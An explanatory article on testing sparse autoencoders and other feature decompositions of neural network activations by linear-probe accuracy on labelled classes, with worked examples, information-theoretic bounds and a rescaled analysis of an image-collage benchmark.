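# Testing Learned Feature Decompositions by Classification Accuracy on Labelled Concepts

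## Probes, learned features and labelled classes

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activation for that input, from the output of earlier layers. Training determines what these numbers respond to, and engineers don't assign them meanings. Researchers use several methods to rewrite activations as combinations of learned features, hoping that each feature will match something a person could name. One way to test such a decomposition is to measure how accurately a simple classifier can use the features to predict labels that people have given the inputs, such as animal, flower, landscape or gem.

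### Activations and mixed neurons

A network would be easy to interpret if each neuron, meaning each number in the activation, stood for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be recognised across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Some neurons track a single concept, but many, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a well-known vision model that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who sees the second neuron fire can't tell which of these four unrelated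 kinds of text is present, or whether the text is of some other kind.

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which says that the network represents more features than the activation has coordinates by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions only roughly at right angles to one another. Each coordinate then takes part in many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced this effect in small artificial networks and compared it with real ones. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, and in transformer language models, the neurons of the first MLP layer (the first block of ordinary neurons) are often extremely polysemantic. Both patterns fit the toy model. But the hypothesis remains unproven for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons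 appeared even though there were enough neurons to give each feature its own. Later methods take from this only the idea that a direction in activation space may be a better unit to study than a single coordinate.

### Writing an activation as a weighted sum

A decomposition fixes a set of directions and describes each activation x by how much of each direction it contains:

x ≈ x̂ = D z + b

The columns of D are the dictionary atoms, each a direction in activation space. The vector z is the code, and each entry is the value of one latent, or learned feature. The vector b is a constant offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction, the approximate activation computed from the code. There are usually many more atoms than activation coordinates, and the code is usually sparse, meaning most latents are zero for any one input.

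A small example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose activations have two coordinates, b is zero, and the dictionary holds three atoms: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) equals both 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, with the code (0.6, 0.8, 0), and d₃, with the code (0, 0, 1). Both codes reconstruct it exactly, so the only reason to prefer the second is that it has fewer active latents.

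A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a decomposition from a large collection of activations. In its basic form it computes the code with one linear step and a cut-off at zero:

z = ReLU(W x + e)

Here W and e are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. Training adjusts W, e, D and b together so as to minimise, on average over the collection,

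‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the latent values, weighted by the constant λ. With λ = 0.1, the two codes above have losses of 0.14 and 0.10. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but small adjustments to the weights do not change the count, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Designers also fix the atoms at unit length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent value and lengthening every atom to match, without making the code sparser. Later designs replace the penalty or the cut-off. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE uses a separate learned threshold for each latent.

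*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early application of an SAE to a language model, in this case a one-layer transformer. It decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's announcement of the work.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Archetypal SAE* that older techniques fit the same equation. These techniques differ in their constraints on D and z. In k-means clustering, the code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the reconstruction is the centre of the nearest cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be at right angles to one another and chooses those that capture the most variance. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in the atoms or the code, so parts cannot cancel each other out. A test that uses only codes and labels therefore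 applies to all of these methods and can compare an SAE with much simpler ones.

### What reconstruction and sparsity leave open

Most improvements to SAEs have aimed at lower reconstruction error for a given number of active latents, but neither quantity measures whether the latents are meaningful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs on language models, illustrates this with an extreme case. An SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could in theory reconstruct perfectly by using a separate latent for every activation. It would then be a lookup table, and a researcher would learn nothing from it about how the network represents anything. The paper concludes that the trade-off between error and sparsity is necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

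The gap also appears in less extreme cases. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. When some directions occurred far more often than others, all four SAEs reached about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The TopK SAE recovered 43%, and in a simpler version, where every direction was equally frequent, it recovered 99.9%. The directions were therefore recoverable,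 at least in the simpler version, and the other three SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well without finding most of them.

This data was artificial, with features that occur independently, and real activations may not be built that way. But the same team found a similar result on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. A JumpReLU SAE whose atoms had to stay close to their random starting directions reached an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for an SAE whose atoms could move freely. Evidently, an SAE can reconstruct activations well even with rather arbitrary atoms.

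On the image model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues compared a TopK SAE with a variant of their own that keeps its atoms close to real activations. The TopK SAE explained 89.5% of the variance and the variant explained 89.3%. In a separate benchmark on image collages, which scores how well single latents match object classes, the TopK method averaged 0.81 and the variant averaged 0.94. These results suggest that methods can be nearly equal on reconstruction and still differ widely on matching classes, but the researchers trained new and much smaller dictionaries for the collages, so the two comparisons did not use the same SAEs.

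If nobody can list the features that a network really has, learned features must be tested against some outside standard, and labels are the most readily available one. Labels are independent of the SAE, since a person decides that a photograph shows a flower without consulting the SAE, and the SAE isn't trained on that decision. However, as Karvonen and colleagues note, labels exist for only a small part of what a language model represents, so label-based tests examine only a fraction of an SAE's latents.

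### Linear probes

These tests usually use a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of its inputs while the network stays fixed. The name and the general method for network layers come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. Montavon and colleagues had already fitted linear classifiers to transformed layer activations in 2011, and language researchers were predicting linguistic properties from activations by 2015.

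For a yes-or-no question the standard probe is logistic regression. It turns an input vector x into a probability of "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c)))

The vector w holds one weight for each input number, and c is a constant. The probe predicts "yes" when p exceeds 0.5, which is exactly when w·x + c is positive. Fitting the probe means choosing w and c so that it gives high probability to the correct labels of the training examples. This problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. To handle several classes, a researcher can fit a single probe that divides the probability among all of them, as Alain and Bengio did, or use one-vs-rest classification, which fits one yes-or-no probe per class (flower against everything else, gem against everything else).

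A probe with many weights can fit its training examples by chance, even when the labels are random, so researchers score it on held-out examples that were not used in the fitting. Accuracy is the fraction of these that the probe labels correctly. It should be compared with the floor, the accuracy reached by always predicting the most common label. With ten equally common classes, a one-vs-rest probe that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time without detecting anything. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect ranking. AUC needs no threshold, and its baseline stays at 0.5 whatever the proportion of positives.

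Alain and Bengio measured probe error at different depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A probe on the input pixels was wrong on 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell almost without interruption in between. Kapil and Upla (2026) report in *TGO-III* that probe accuracy also rises with depth in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

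Probes can be more accurate on later layers, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the class than the layer it was computed from. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that the network gradually puts the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can read the class, and a low score does not show that information about the class is absent.

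### A probe for "flower" on six images

Suppose a decomposition has three latents, and a researcher has fitted a "flower" probe to their values on some training images. The probe's weights are 2, 0 and −2, and its constant is −0.4. The following values for six held-out images are invented.

| Image | Flower? | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Weighted sum plus constant | Probability of "flower" |
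|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | yes | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.97 |
| Tulip | yes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| Daisy in long grass | yes | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Butterfly | no | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Hedge | no | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Dog | no | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −4.4 | 0.01 |

The probe classifies all six images correctly, an accuracy of 1 against a floor of 0.5. Latent 1 looks like a petal detector, latent 2 like a greenery detector and latent 3 like an animal detector, although the probe doesn't use these names. With so few images, one mistake would have lowered the accuracy to 0.83.

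### Three places to take a score

A researcher can predict the class from one latent, several latents, the whole code or the reconstruction. These choices can give different results for the same decomposition and images.

A single-latent score uses one latent and one threshold. Latent 1 is the natural choice in the example. A threshold of 1 identifies the rose and the tulip but misses the daisy, while a threshold of 0.2 identifies all three flowers but wrongly includes the butterfly. Both give an accuracy of 5/6, the highest possible with this latent. Its AUC is 8/9 because it ranks the flower above the non-flower in every one of the nine pairs except the daisy and the butterfly. The collage benchmark of Fel and colleagues uses scores of this kind, which help show whether the decomposition has a separate latent for the class.

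Reading more latents relaxes that requirement. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe restricted to k selected latents, and a full-code probe reads all of them. Karvonen and colleagues compare each latent's average value on positive and negative examples, then fit a probe to the k latents whose averages differ most, with k equal to 1, 2 or 5. If the training images resemble the six in the table, latents 1 and 3 differ strongly between flowers and other things, while latent 2 averages 0.67 on both. A probe on latents 1 and 3 then does as well as the full-code probe, because latent 3 distinguishes the butterfly from the flowers. "Flower" is therefore easy to read from the code, although no single latent matches it.

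The third place to apply a probe is the reconstruction x̂. The researcher can fit a new probe to reconstructions or apply, unchanged, one already fitted to the original activations. Two SAEBench tests build on this by setting chosen latents to zero and recording how the accuracy of existing probes changes on the SAE's output. Probe accuracy on x̂ reflects the information about the class that remains in the reconstruction, whichever latents carry it.

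The reconstruction and the whole code are closely related, as a line of algebra shows. A probe on the reconstruction computes

w·(D z + b) + c = (Dᵀw)·z + (w·b + c)

which is itself a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant. Whatever a linear probe can separate in the reconstruction, a full-code probe can therefore separate too, provided that there are enough examples to find the right weights. The converse fails when atoms outnumber coordinates. In the dictionary of three atoms above, two different activations might receive the codes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A full-code probe can give them different labels. Both have the reconstruction (0.6, 0.8), so any probe on the reconstruction must label them alike.

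## What it means for semantic information to be preserved

Suppose a full-code probe sorts held-out photographs into animals, flowers, landscapes and gems with 95% accuracy. It is tempting to conclude that the decomposition has preserved the meaning of the images. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the use of probes in language research and found that people have taken good scores to show several different things, such as the quality of a representation or the readability of the information in it, often without defining these terms. For a decomposition, at least four claims need separating:

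1. Some method, however elaborate, can recover the class from the code.
2. A linear probe can recover the class from the code.
3. A single latent carries the class.
4. The network uses the class.

A latent with a threshold is a linear probe with one non-zero weight, so a class that one latent carries is also linearly readable, and a linearly readable class is recoverable. Neither implication holds in reverse, and none of these three properties shows that the network uses the class.

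### Where the claims come apart

Information can be recoverable without being linearly readable. For example, Alain and Bengio's linear probe on raw pixels almost always misclassified the image, but ResNet-50 is far more accurate using the same pixels.

In the six-image example, "flower" is linearly readable but has no latent of its own. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, found something similar in a network that estimates the direction of incoming particles from light pulses in the IceCube detector. A linear probe on the activation separated the events with the largest direction errors from those with the smallest, with an AUC of 0.925, but none of the 1,024 latents of their SAE passed the tests for tracking this error. The probe was trained on the activation rather than the code, but the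 SAE explained about 99.4% of the variance, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to be why no latent passed.

The same SAE also had a latent that distinguished bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with an AUC of 0.91, but the network barely used it to estimate direction. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the average direction error changed by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as when they removed unrelated latents. Replacing the whole activation with its average moved the estimated direction by 56 degrees. They then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the direction error, and this output did depend on the latent. A claim that a network uses some information is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's "use criterion", a philosophical account that likewise requires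 a system to use the information to perform a particular task. The paper objects that tying representation to tasks makes claims about representation less general.

Language research also suggests that a model may not use the information a probe can find in its activations. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and his co-authors trained models on examples that all had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the training task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

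### Information cannot grow, but accuracy can

Information theory makes the claim of bare recoverability exact. The entropy H(Y) of a label Y measures the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the input. For M equally common classes it is log₂ M bits, so four classes hold 2 bits. The mutual information between the label and the activation x is the amount by which knowing x reduces that uncertainty:

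I(Y; x) = H(Y) − H(Y | x)

This definition assumes an ideal reader, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how labels and activations go together. For such a reader, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(Y; x̂) ≤ I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; x)

The SAE computes the code z from x alone, and the reconstruction x̂ from z alone. Anyone who can predict the label Y from z can therefore predict it equally well from x by running the encoder first. The amount of information about Y is the same in x, z and x̂ if each step can be undone, or if whatever a step discards is irrelevant to Y.

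In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that if the model BERT never gives two sentences the same activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. This follows without any experiment. Whether an SAE preserves information is a less trivial question, because the encoder's cut-off at zero can give different activations the same code. But mutual information cannot explain why a probe might do better on the code than on the activation.

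The function XOR ("exactly one of the two") shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have two coordinates, each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is "yes" when exactly one coordinate is 1. An SAE has three latents:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), z₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Its atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). (Giving the last atom unit length would only rescale z₃.)

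| Activation | Label | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | yes | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | yes | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | no | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) |

No linear probe on the activation can get all four right. It would need w₁ + c and w₂ + c to be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, would be positive. It would also need c and w₁ + w₂ + c to be zero or less, so the same sum would be zero or less. The best possible linear accuracy is therefore 75%. The probe z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 on the code gets all four right. The reconstruction equals the activation, so the best linear accuracy on it is again 75%. The mutual information is 1 bit for the activation, the code and the reconstruction, even though their linear accuracies differ.

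The gain comes entirely from the cut-off. Without it, the code would be a linear function of the activation, and a probe on the code could do nothing that a probe on the activation could not. In a LessWrong discussion of SAE probes that included the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, another commenter argued that an SAE's imperfect reconstruction means its code contains strictly less information than the activation, and that since the code is also "basically linear", a probe on it can learn only some of what a probe on the activation can. Neither step holds in general. The decoder may cause the imperfect reconstruction even if the code keeps all the information about the class, and "basically linear" ignores the cut-off, which is the one operation that can help. The argument may still be roughly right for an SAE whose cut-off does little to separate the classes.

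A real network provides similar but less clear evidence. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an image classifier that can be run backwards from its last convolutional layer to the original image, with a relative error of about three parts in a million. No layer up to that point discards information about the image, yet a linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes became more accurate with depth, as it did on an ordinary ResNet. However, the researchers averaged each layer's values over positions in the image before fitting the classifier. Averaging discards information, and it may discard more about the class in early layers than in late ones. Part of the rise in accuracy could therefore come from a difference in how much class information the classifier received.

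### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal reader with a limited one. They begin with a set V of permitted predictors, called the predictive family, which might contain every logistic-regression probe. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the labels, and its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. The definitions are then:

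H_V(Y | x) = the lowest average loss that any f in V can reach when it sees x

H_V(Y) = the lowest average loss that any f in V can reach without seeing x

I_V(x → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | x)

The last quantity is the V-information, or usable information, that x provides about Y. (Strictly, "lowest" means a limit that the predictors may approach without reaching.) The family V must include predictors that ignore the input, so that usable information is never negative. A probe can ignore its input by setting its weights to zero. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, usable information gives a precise meaning to "recoverable by a linear probe".

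Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of text encrypted with RSA, a common encryption scheme. An ideal reader could break the encryption, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text. A realistic reader gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, explains that a feature adds no information in such cases and only makes existing information easier to use. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the same idea for probes, treating the set of probes a researcher allows as the predictive family.

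In the XOR example, the best logistic regression on the activation has zero weights and gives every point a probability of 0.5. The usable information is therefore 0 bits for the activation, 1 bit for the code and 0 bits for the reconstruction. A linear threshold still labels three of the four points correctly, so accuracy and usable information can differ even when all the probes are linear.

They can also differ in the opposite direction. The probe in the flower table labels all six images correctly, but it isn't confident about all of them. A predictor that couldn't see the images would give each label a probability of 0.5, a loss of 1 bit. The probe gives the rose's correct label a probability of 0.97, which reduces the loss by 0.96 bits. It gives the hedge's correct label, "not a flower", a probability of only 0.60, which reduces the loss by 0.26 bits. The average reduction over the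 six images is 0.64 bits, out of a possible 1. Multiplying the probe's weights and constant by ten would leave every predicted label the same but raise the average to 0.99, so the 0.64 partly reflects the scale of the weights. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that these values can be negative for single examples, although their average under the best predictor cannot. A value is negative when the predictor would have done better by ignoring the input, as it would if this probe labelled an image wrongly.

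Xu and colleagues also proved bounds on the error from estimating usable information with a finite sample. For a restricted family of linear predictors of a numerical label, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. But usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, even if a researcher has too little data to find it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead proposes a measure that depends on the amount of data. This measure, "Bayesian mutual information", can also increase through processing, since a task may take fewer examples to learn from a better representation.

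### Turning accuracy into bits

Most studies report accuracy rather than probabilities. Fano's inequality converts an accuracy into a minimum amount of mutual information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it as follows, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Pₑ is the fraction of wrong predictions and M is the number of classes:

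H(Y | Ŷ) ≤ H₂(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M − 1)

H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. The right-hand side describes a way to find the true class from the prediction. The first step is to ask whether the prediction is correct, which takes at most H₂(Pₑ) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens with probability Pₑ, at most M − 1 classes remain, and identifying the true one takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits.

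For four equally common classes and 95% accuracy, H₂(0.05) is 0.286 and 0.05 × log₂ 3 is 0.079. At most 0.366 bits of uncertainty remain, so the prediction provides at least 2 − 0.366 = 1.63 bits about the class. The probe computed its prediction from the code, so by the data-processing inequality the code provides at least as much, and so does the activation. The same calculation for other accuracies gives:

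| Accuracy on four equally common classes | Minimum information about the class |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 80% | 0.96 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 95% | 1.63 bits |
| 99% | 1.90 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

A simpler version of the inequality, common in textbooks, guarantees only (1 − Pₑ) log₂ M − 1 bits. With four classes and 95% accuracy, that is 0.9 bits, so the full version is worth using when there are few classes.

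These figures are minimums, and the true amount can be much higher. Suppose a probe labels every animal and flower correctly but always swaps landscapes and gems. Its accuracy is 50%, for which the minimum in the table is 0.21 bits, but anyone who knows about the swap can recover every image's class from the predictions. The calculation also uses the accuracy over all relevant images, which a test set only estimates. With 200 test images, a measured accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the true accuracy were 92%, the minimum would be 1.47 bits.

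The number of classes limits how much information a classification score can show that a code preserves. With four equally common classes, even a perfect score shows only 2 bits. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), linear probes sorted photographs into the 100 classes of mini-ImageNet, and all the probes on the image model BLIP and on its SAEs exceeded 90% accuracy. If the classes are equally common, 90% accuracy guarantees about 5.5 bits, well over twice the maximum for four classes.

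### A perfect score with most of the image gone

Suppose a decomposition has four latents, one for each class. Each image activates only the latent for its class, always with the value 1, and that latent's atom is the average activation of the class. A rose, a tulip and a daisy therefore all get the same reconstruction. The full-code probe scores 100%, and so does each latent on its own class, but the code loses species, colour and pose. Suppose also that each class contains 16 equally common kinds, such as species of animal or types of gem, and that the activation distinguishes all 64. The activation then holds 6 bits of information about the kind, and the code keeps only 2 of them. Even an ideal classifier could name the kind correctly from the code only one time in sixteen.

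Reconstruction error or finer labels would reveal what this decomposition loses, because its atoms capture only the differences between class averages. *NeuCEPT* (2022) describes a real case in which the choice of labels hid a difference between two versions of LeNet, a small image network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. Linear probes for even and odd gave nearly the same results on both versions, but probes for the ten digits gave clearly different results.

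Conversely, a code can preserve all the information and still fail the test. Suppose we write the values of an ideal code as a string of bits, encrypt the string with a secret key and read the result as a new list of numbers. Anyone with the key can recover the original code exactly, so the mutual information with every label is unchanged, but a linear probe would score about 25% on the four classes. Alain and Bengio make the same point with a picture of a lion printed beside the raw contents of its image file. The file contents hold more information, but a person could recognise the lion in time to react only from the picture.

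A scramble has to be non-linear to defeat a linear probe. Encryption, for example, leaves the information recoverable but not linearly readable. If R is a rotation, a probe with weights Rw on the rotated code Rz computes the same sum as a probe with weights w on z, so full-code accuracy does not change. Single-latent scores may still drop sharply because each new coordinate mixes many of the old latents, so a rotated code can be linearly readable even when no class has a latent of its own.

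In the LessWrong discussion, Marks argued that some probing experiments do not test whether an SAE is complete. He expected that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents, probes restricted to a few latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes on the activation. One of the researchers behind the experiments replied that if ordinary probes do much better, that is still evidence against SAEs, since it suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. This reply is convincing if the aim is to have latents that make a chosen concept easy to use, but it doesn't show that information about the concept is missing.

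### From high accuracy to preserved meaning

The reasoning from a good score to a claim about meaning can be set out as an argument:

1. The labels stand for the meaning at issue.
2. The probe reads the class from the code and does not learn the class itself.
3. The score beats suitable baselines.
4. The test examples are representative of the inputs that matter.
5. Therefore, the decomposition preserves the semantic information.

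Even if all four premises are true, they support a claim only about these classes and readers at least as capable as the probe. They don't establish that a single latent encodes the class or that the network uses it.

The labels don't capture the relevant meaning when the question is more detailed than the classes. A researcher can't use four broad categories to test whether a decomposition preserves what a photograph shows, as the four-latent code demonstrates. The labels also fail when the probe relies on a shortcut cue that correlates with the class, such as the green background of most flower photographs.

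Researchers disagree about whether to distinguish a probe that reads a class from one that learns it. The usual worry is that a flexible probe may memorise examples or compute the class from inputs that do not make it explicit. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction. They argue that probing estimates mutual information and that every probe gives a lower-bound estimate of it, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. This is sound advice for testing whether a class is recoverable at all, but not for testing whether it is linearly readable. In the XOR example, a small neural network could score 100% on the activation, the code and the reconstruction alike, which would hide the difference between them.

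Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show why ease of extraction matters. They used deep probes to compare BERT's activations with simple word vectors that ignore context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and for Turkish the estimate was 4.2% lower than for the word vectors. With perfect probes, BERT could not have done worse, since its activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to limited training data. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, which they say is lacking, except possibly in the work of Xu and colleagues. A researcher who adopts usable information can keep a modest form of the premise by choosing a family of probes in advance and limiting the claim to that family.

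The premise about baselines is false if a trivial method would score as well. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be judged without a comparison. Chance accuracy for four equally common classes is 25%, but a demanding baseline can be far higher. When Alain and Bengio placed probes in an untrained network for reading handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights, with the biggest improvement at the first ReLU. A good score on a code may therefore owe little to what the network or the SAE has learned. Testing whether the code preserves information also requires a comparison with the activation, since a code that scores 95% has lost accuracy if the activation scores 99% but not if it scores 95%.

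Finally, the examples may differ from the inputs that matter, in content or in class proportions. Suppose 97% of the images the network receives in use are landscapes, and the other three classes make up 1% each. The label then has only 0.24 bits of entropy, so the guarantee of 1.63 bits from the balanced test set cannot hold. If the probe's accuracy remained at 95%, it would do worse than a rule that always predicts "landscape", which would be 97% accurate.

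## Scoring one feature per class on image collages

Photographs rarely come with a full list of their contents, so a latent that matches none of the labels may be meaningless or may track something nobody labelled. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by assembling images from fixed sets of objects, so they knew exactly what each image contained. Their test, the Soft Identifiability Benchmark, produced the DINOv2 averages given earlier. Its name refers to theorems about when training is certain to recover the factors that generated a dataset. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that checking such recovery requires access to the true concepts, which the collages provide.

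### The collages and the formula

Fel and colleagues used the image generator Midjourney to make twelve sets of objects: animals, birds, books, candy, cards, cocktails, flowers, gems, landscapes, planets, potions and watches. Each object within a set, such as one type of gem, is its own class. A program then combined four different objects from one set into each collage, making 2,000 training collages and 2,000 test collages per set.

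Four image networks (DINOv2, ResNet50, SigLIP and a vision transformer, ViT) turned each collage into a pooled activation, a single vector for the whole image. Fel and colleagues trained each decomposition on these vectors and gave it exactly as many latents as the set had objects. The score for object j is

Accuracy_j = max over i and λ of P((zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ)

Here yⱼ records whether object j is in the collage, zᵢ is the value of latent i, and λ is a threshold. For each object, the formula takes the latent and threshold that most often correctly predict whether the object is present. The result for a dataset is the average over its objects.

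The search covers 100 thresholds per latent, at the 1st to the 100th percentile of its values. With this spacing, a latent that ranks the collages perfectly loses at most about half a percentage point of accuracy. A threshold at the 100th percentile labels every collage "absent", because no value in the data exceeds it.

### Archetypal SAEs and the published scores

The benchmark accompanied a new kind of SAE. Two ordinary SAEs trained on the same activations can end up with quite different atoms, and Fel and colleagues wanted to make the atoms more stable. In their archetypal SAE (A-SAE), every atom is a weighted average of reference activations:

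dᵢ = Σₘ wᵢₘ cₘ, with all wᵢₘ ≥ 0 and Σₘ wᵢₘ = 1

The reference points cₘ are the centres of k-means clusters, because training a dictionary built from every activation would take too much compute. Each atom is a weighted average of these centres, so it lies in the convex hull of the data, the region that such averages can reach. The relaxed version (RA-SAE) adds to each atom a small learned offset of size at most δ. The constraints apply only to the atoms, not to the encoder that computes the code.

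The benchmark averages over all twelve datasets are:

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.7645 | 0.7582 | 0.7639 | 0.7634 |
| k-means | 0.7678 | 0.7624 | 0.7684 | 0.7702 |
| PCA | 0.7979 | 0.8291 | 0.8062 | 0.8075 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.8297 | 0.8327 | 0.8358 | 0.8423 |
| Basic SAE | 0.8047 | 0.8167 | 0.8126 | 0.8223 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.8010 | 0.7988 | 0.8131 | 0.8053 |
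| TopK SAE | 0.8135 | 0.8150 | 0.8289 | 0.8328 |
| RA-SAE | 0.9447 | 0.9602 | 0.9585 | 0.9586 |
| A-SAE | 0.9482 | 0.9631 | 0.9602 | 0.9615 |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of non-negative matrix factorisation that accept activations with negative entries. Semi-NMF, a much older method than SAEs, beats all three ordinary SAEs on every network, and even PCA beats them on ResNet. The archetypal SAEs score far higher than every other method. But the table doesn't show how much of a score like 0.81 a method could get without learning any meaningful features.

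### Always answering "absent"

Each collage contains four of the c objects in its set, so a rule that always answers "absent" has an average accuracy of

1 − 4/c

This is the floor, which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20. The average is exact even if some objects appear more often than others, because every collage contains exactly four objects.

Two methods barely exceed the floor. On ResNet's activations for the animals, convex NMF scores 0.7647, which matches the floor for 17 objects (13/17) to four decimal places, and K-means scores 0.7670. Fel and colleagues give only a range of "9 to 20" objects per dataset, so each dataset's count has to be inferred from the lowest scores. Convex NMF on ResNet scores 0.6939 for landscapes, close to the floor of 0.6923 for 13 objects, and 0.6102 for flowers, fairly close to the floor of 0.60 for 10. Its scores for cocktails, gems and potions lie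 between 0.8086 and 0.8111, around the floor of 0.8095 for 21 objects. The other seven datasets all appear to have 17 objects.

A count of 21 contradicts the stated range. The inferred counts run from 10 to 21, one more at each end than the published 9 to 20, and an unused entry in the list of labels could explain the difference. An object that never appears gets a perfect score from "always absent". Averaging it with c real objects gives

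(c(1 − 4/c) + 1) / (c + 1) = 1 − 4/(c + 1)

which is the floor for one more object. Animals would then have 16 real objects and one empty label. This is a guess, but the rescaled scores below come out the same either way.

### Rescaling the scores

A fairer scale puts the floor at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

rescaled score = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

This score is the share of the trivial rule's mistakes that the latent avoids. If there are 17 animals, each appears in about 471 of the 2,000 test collages, so the trivial rule of always answering "absent" makes about 471 mistakes per animal. On DINOv2, the best latents of the TopK SAE make about 419 mistakes and those of the A-SAE about 113. Their raw accuracies of 0.7906 and 0.9433 therefore become scores of 0.11 and 0.76.

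The next table applies the same calculation to five of the datasets, all on DINOv2, with the inferred counts.

| Dataset | Inferred count | Floor | TopK | A-SAE | TopK rescaled | A-SAE rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 17 | 0.765 | 0.791 | 0.943 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Cocktails | 21 | 0.810 | 0.841 | 0.890 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Gems | 21 | 0.810 | 0.850 | 0.959 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Landscapes | 13 | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.968 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
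| Flowers | 10 | 0.600 | 0.773 | 0.959 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

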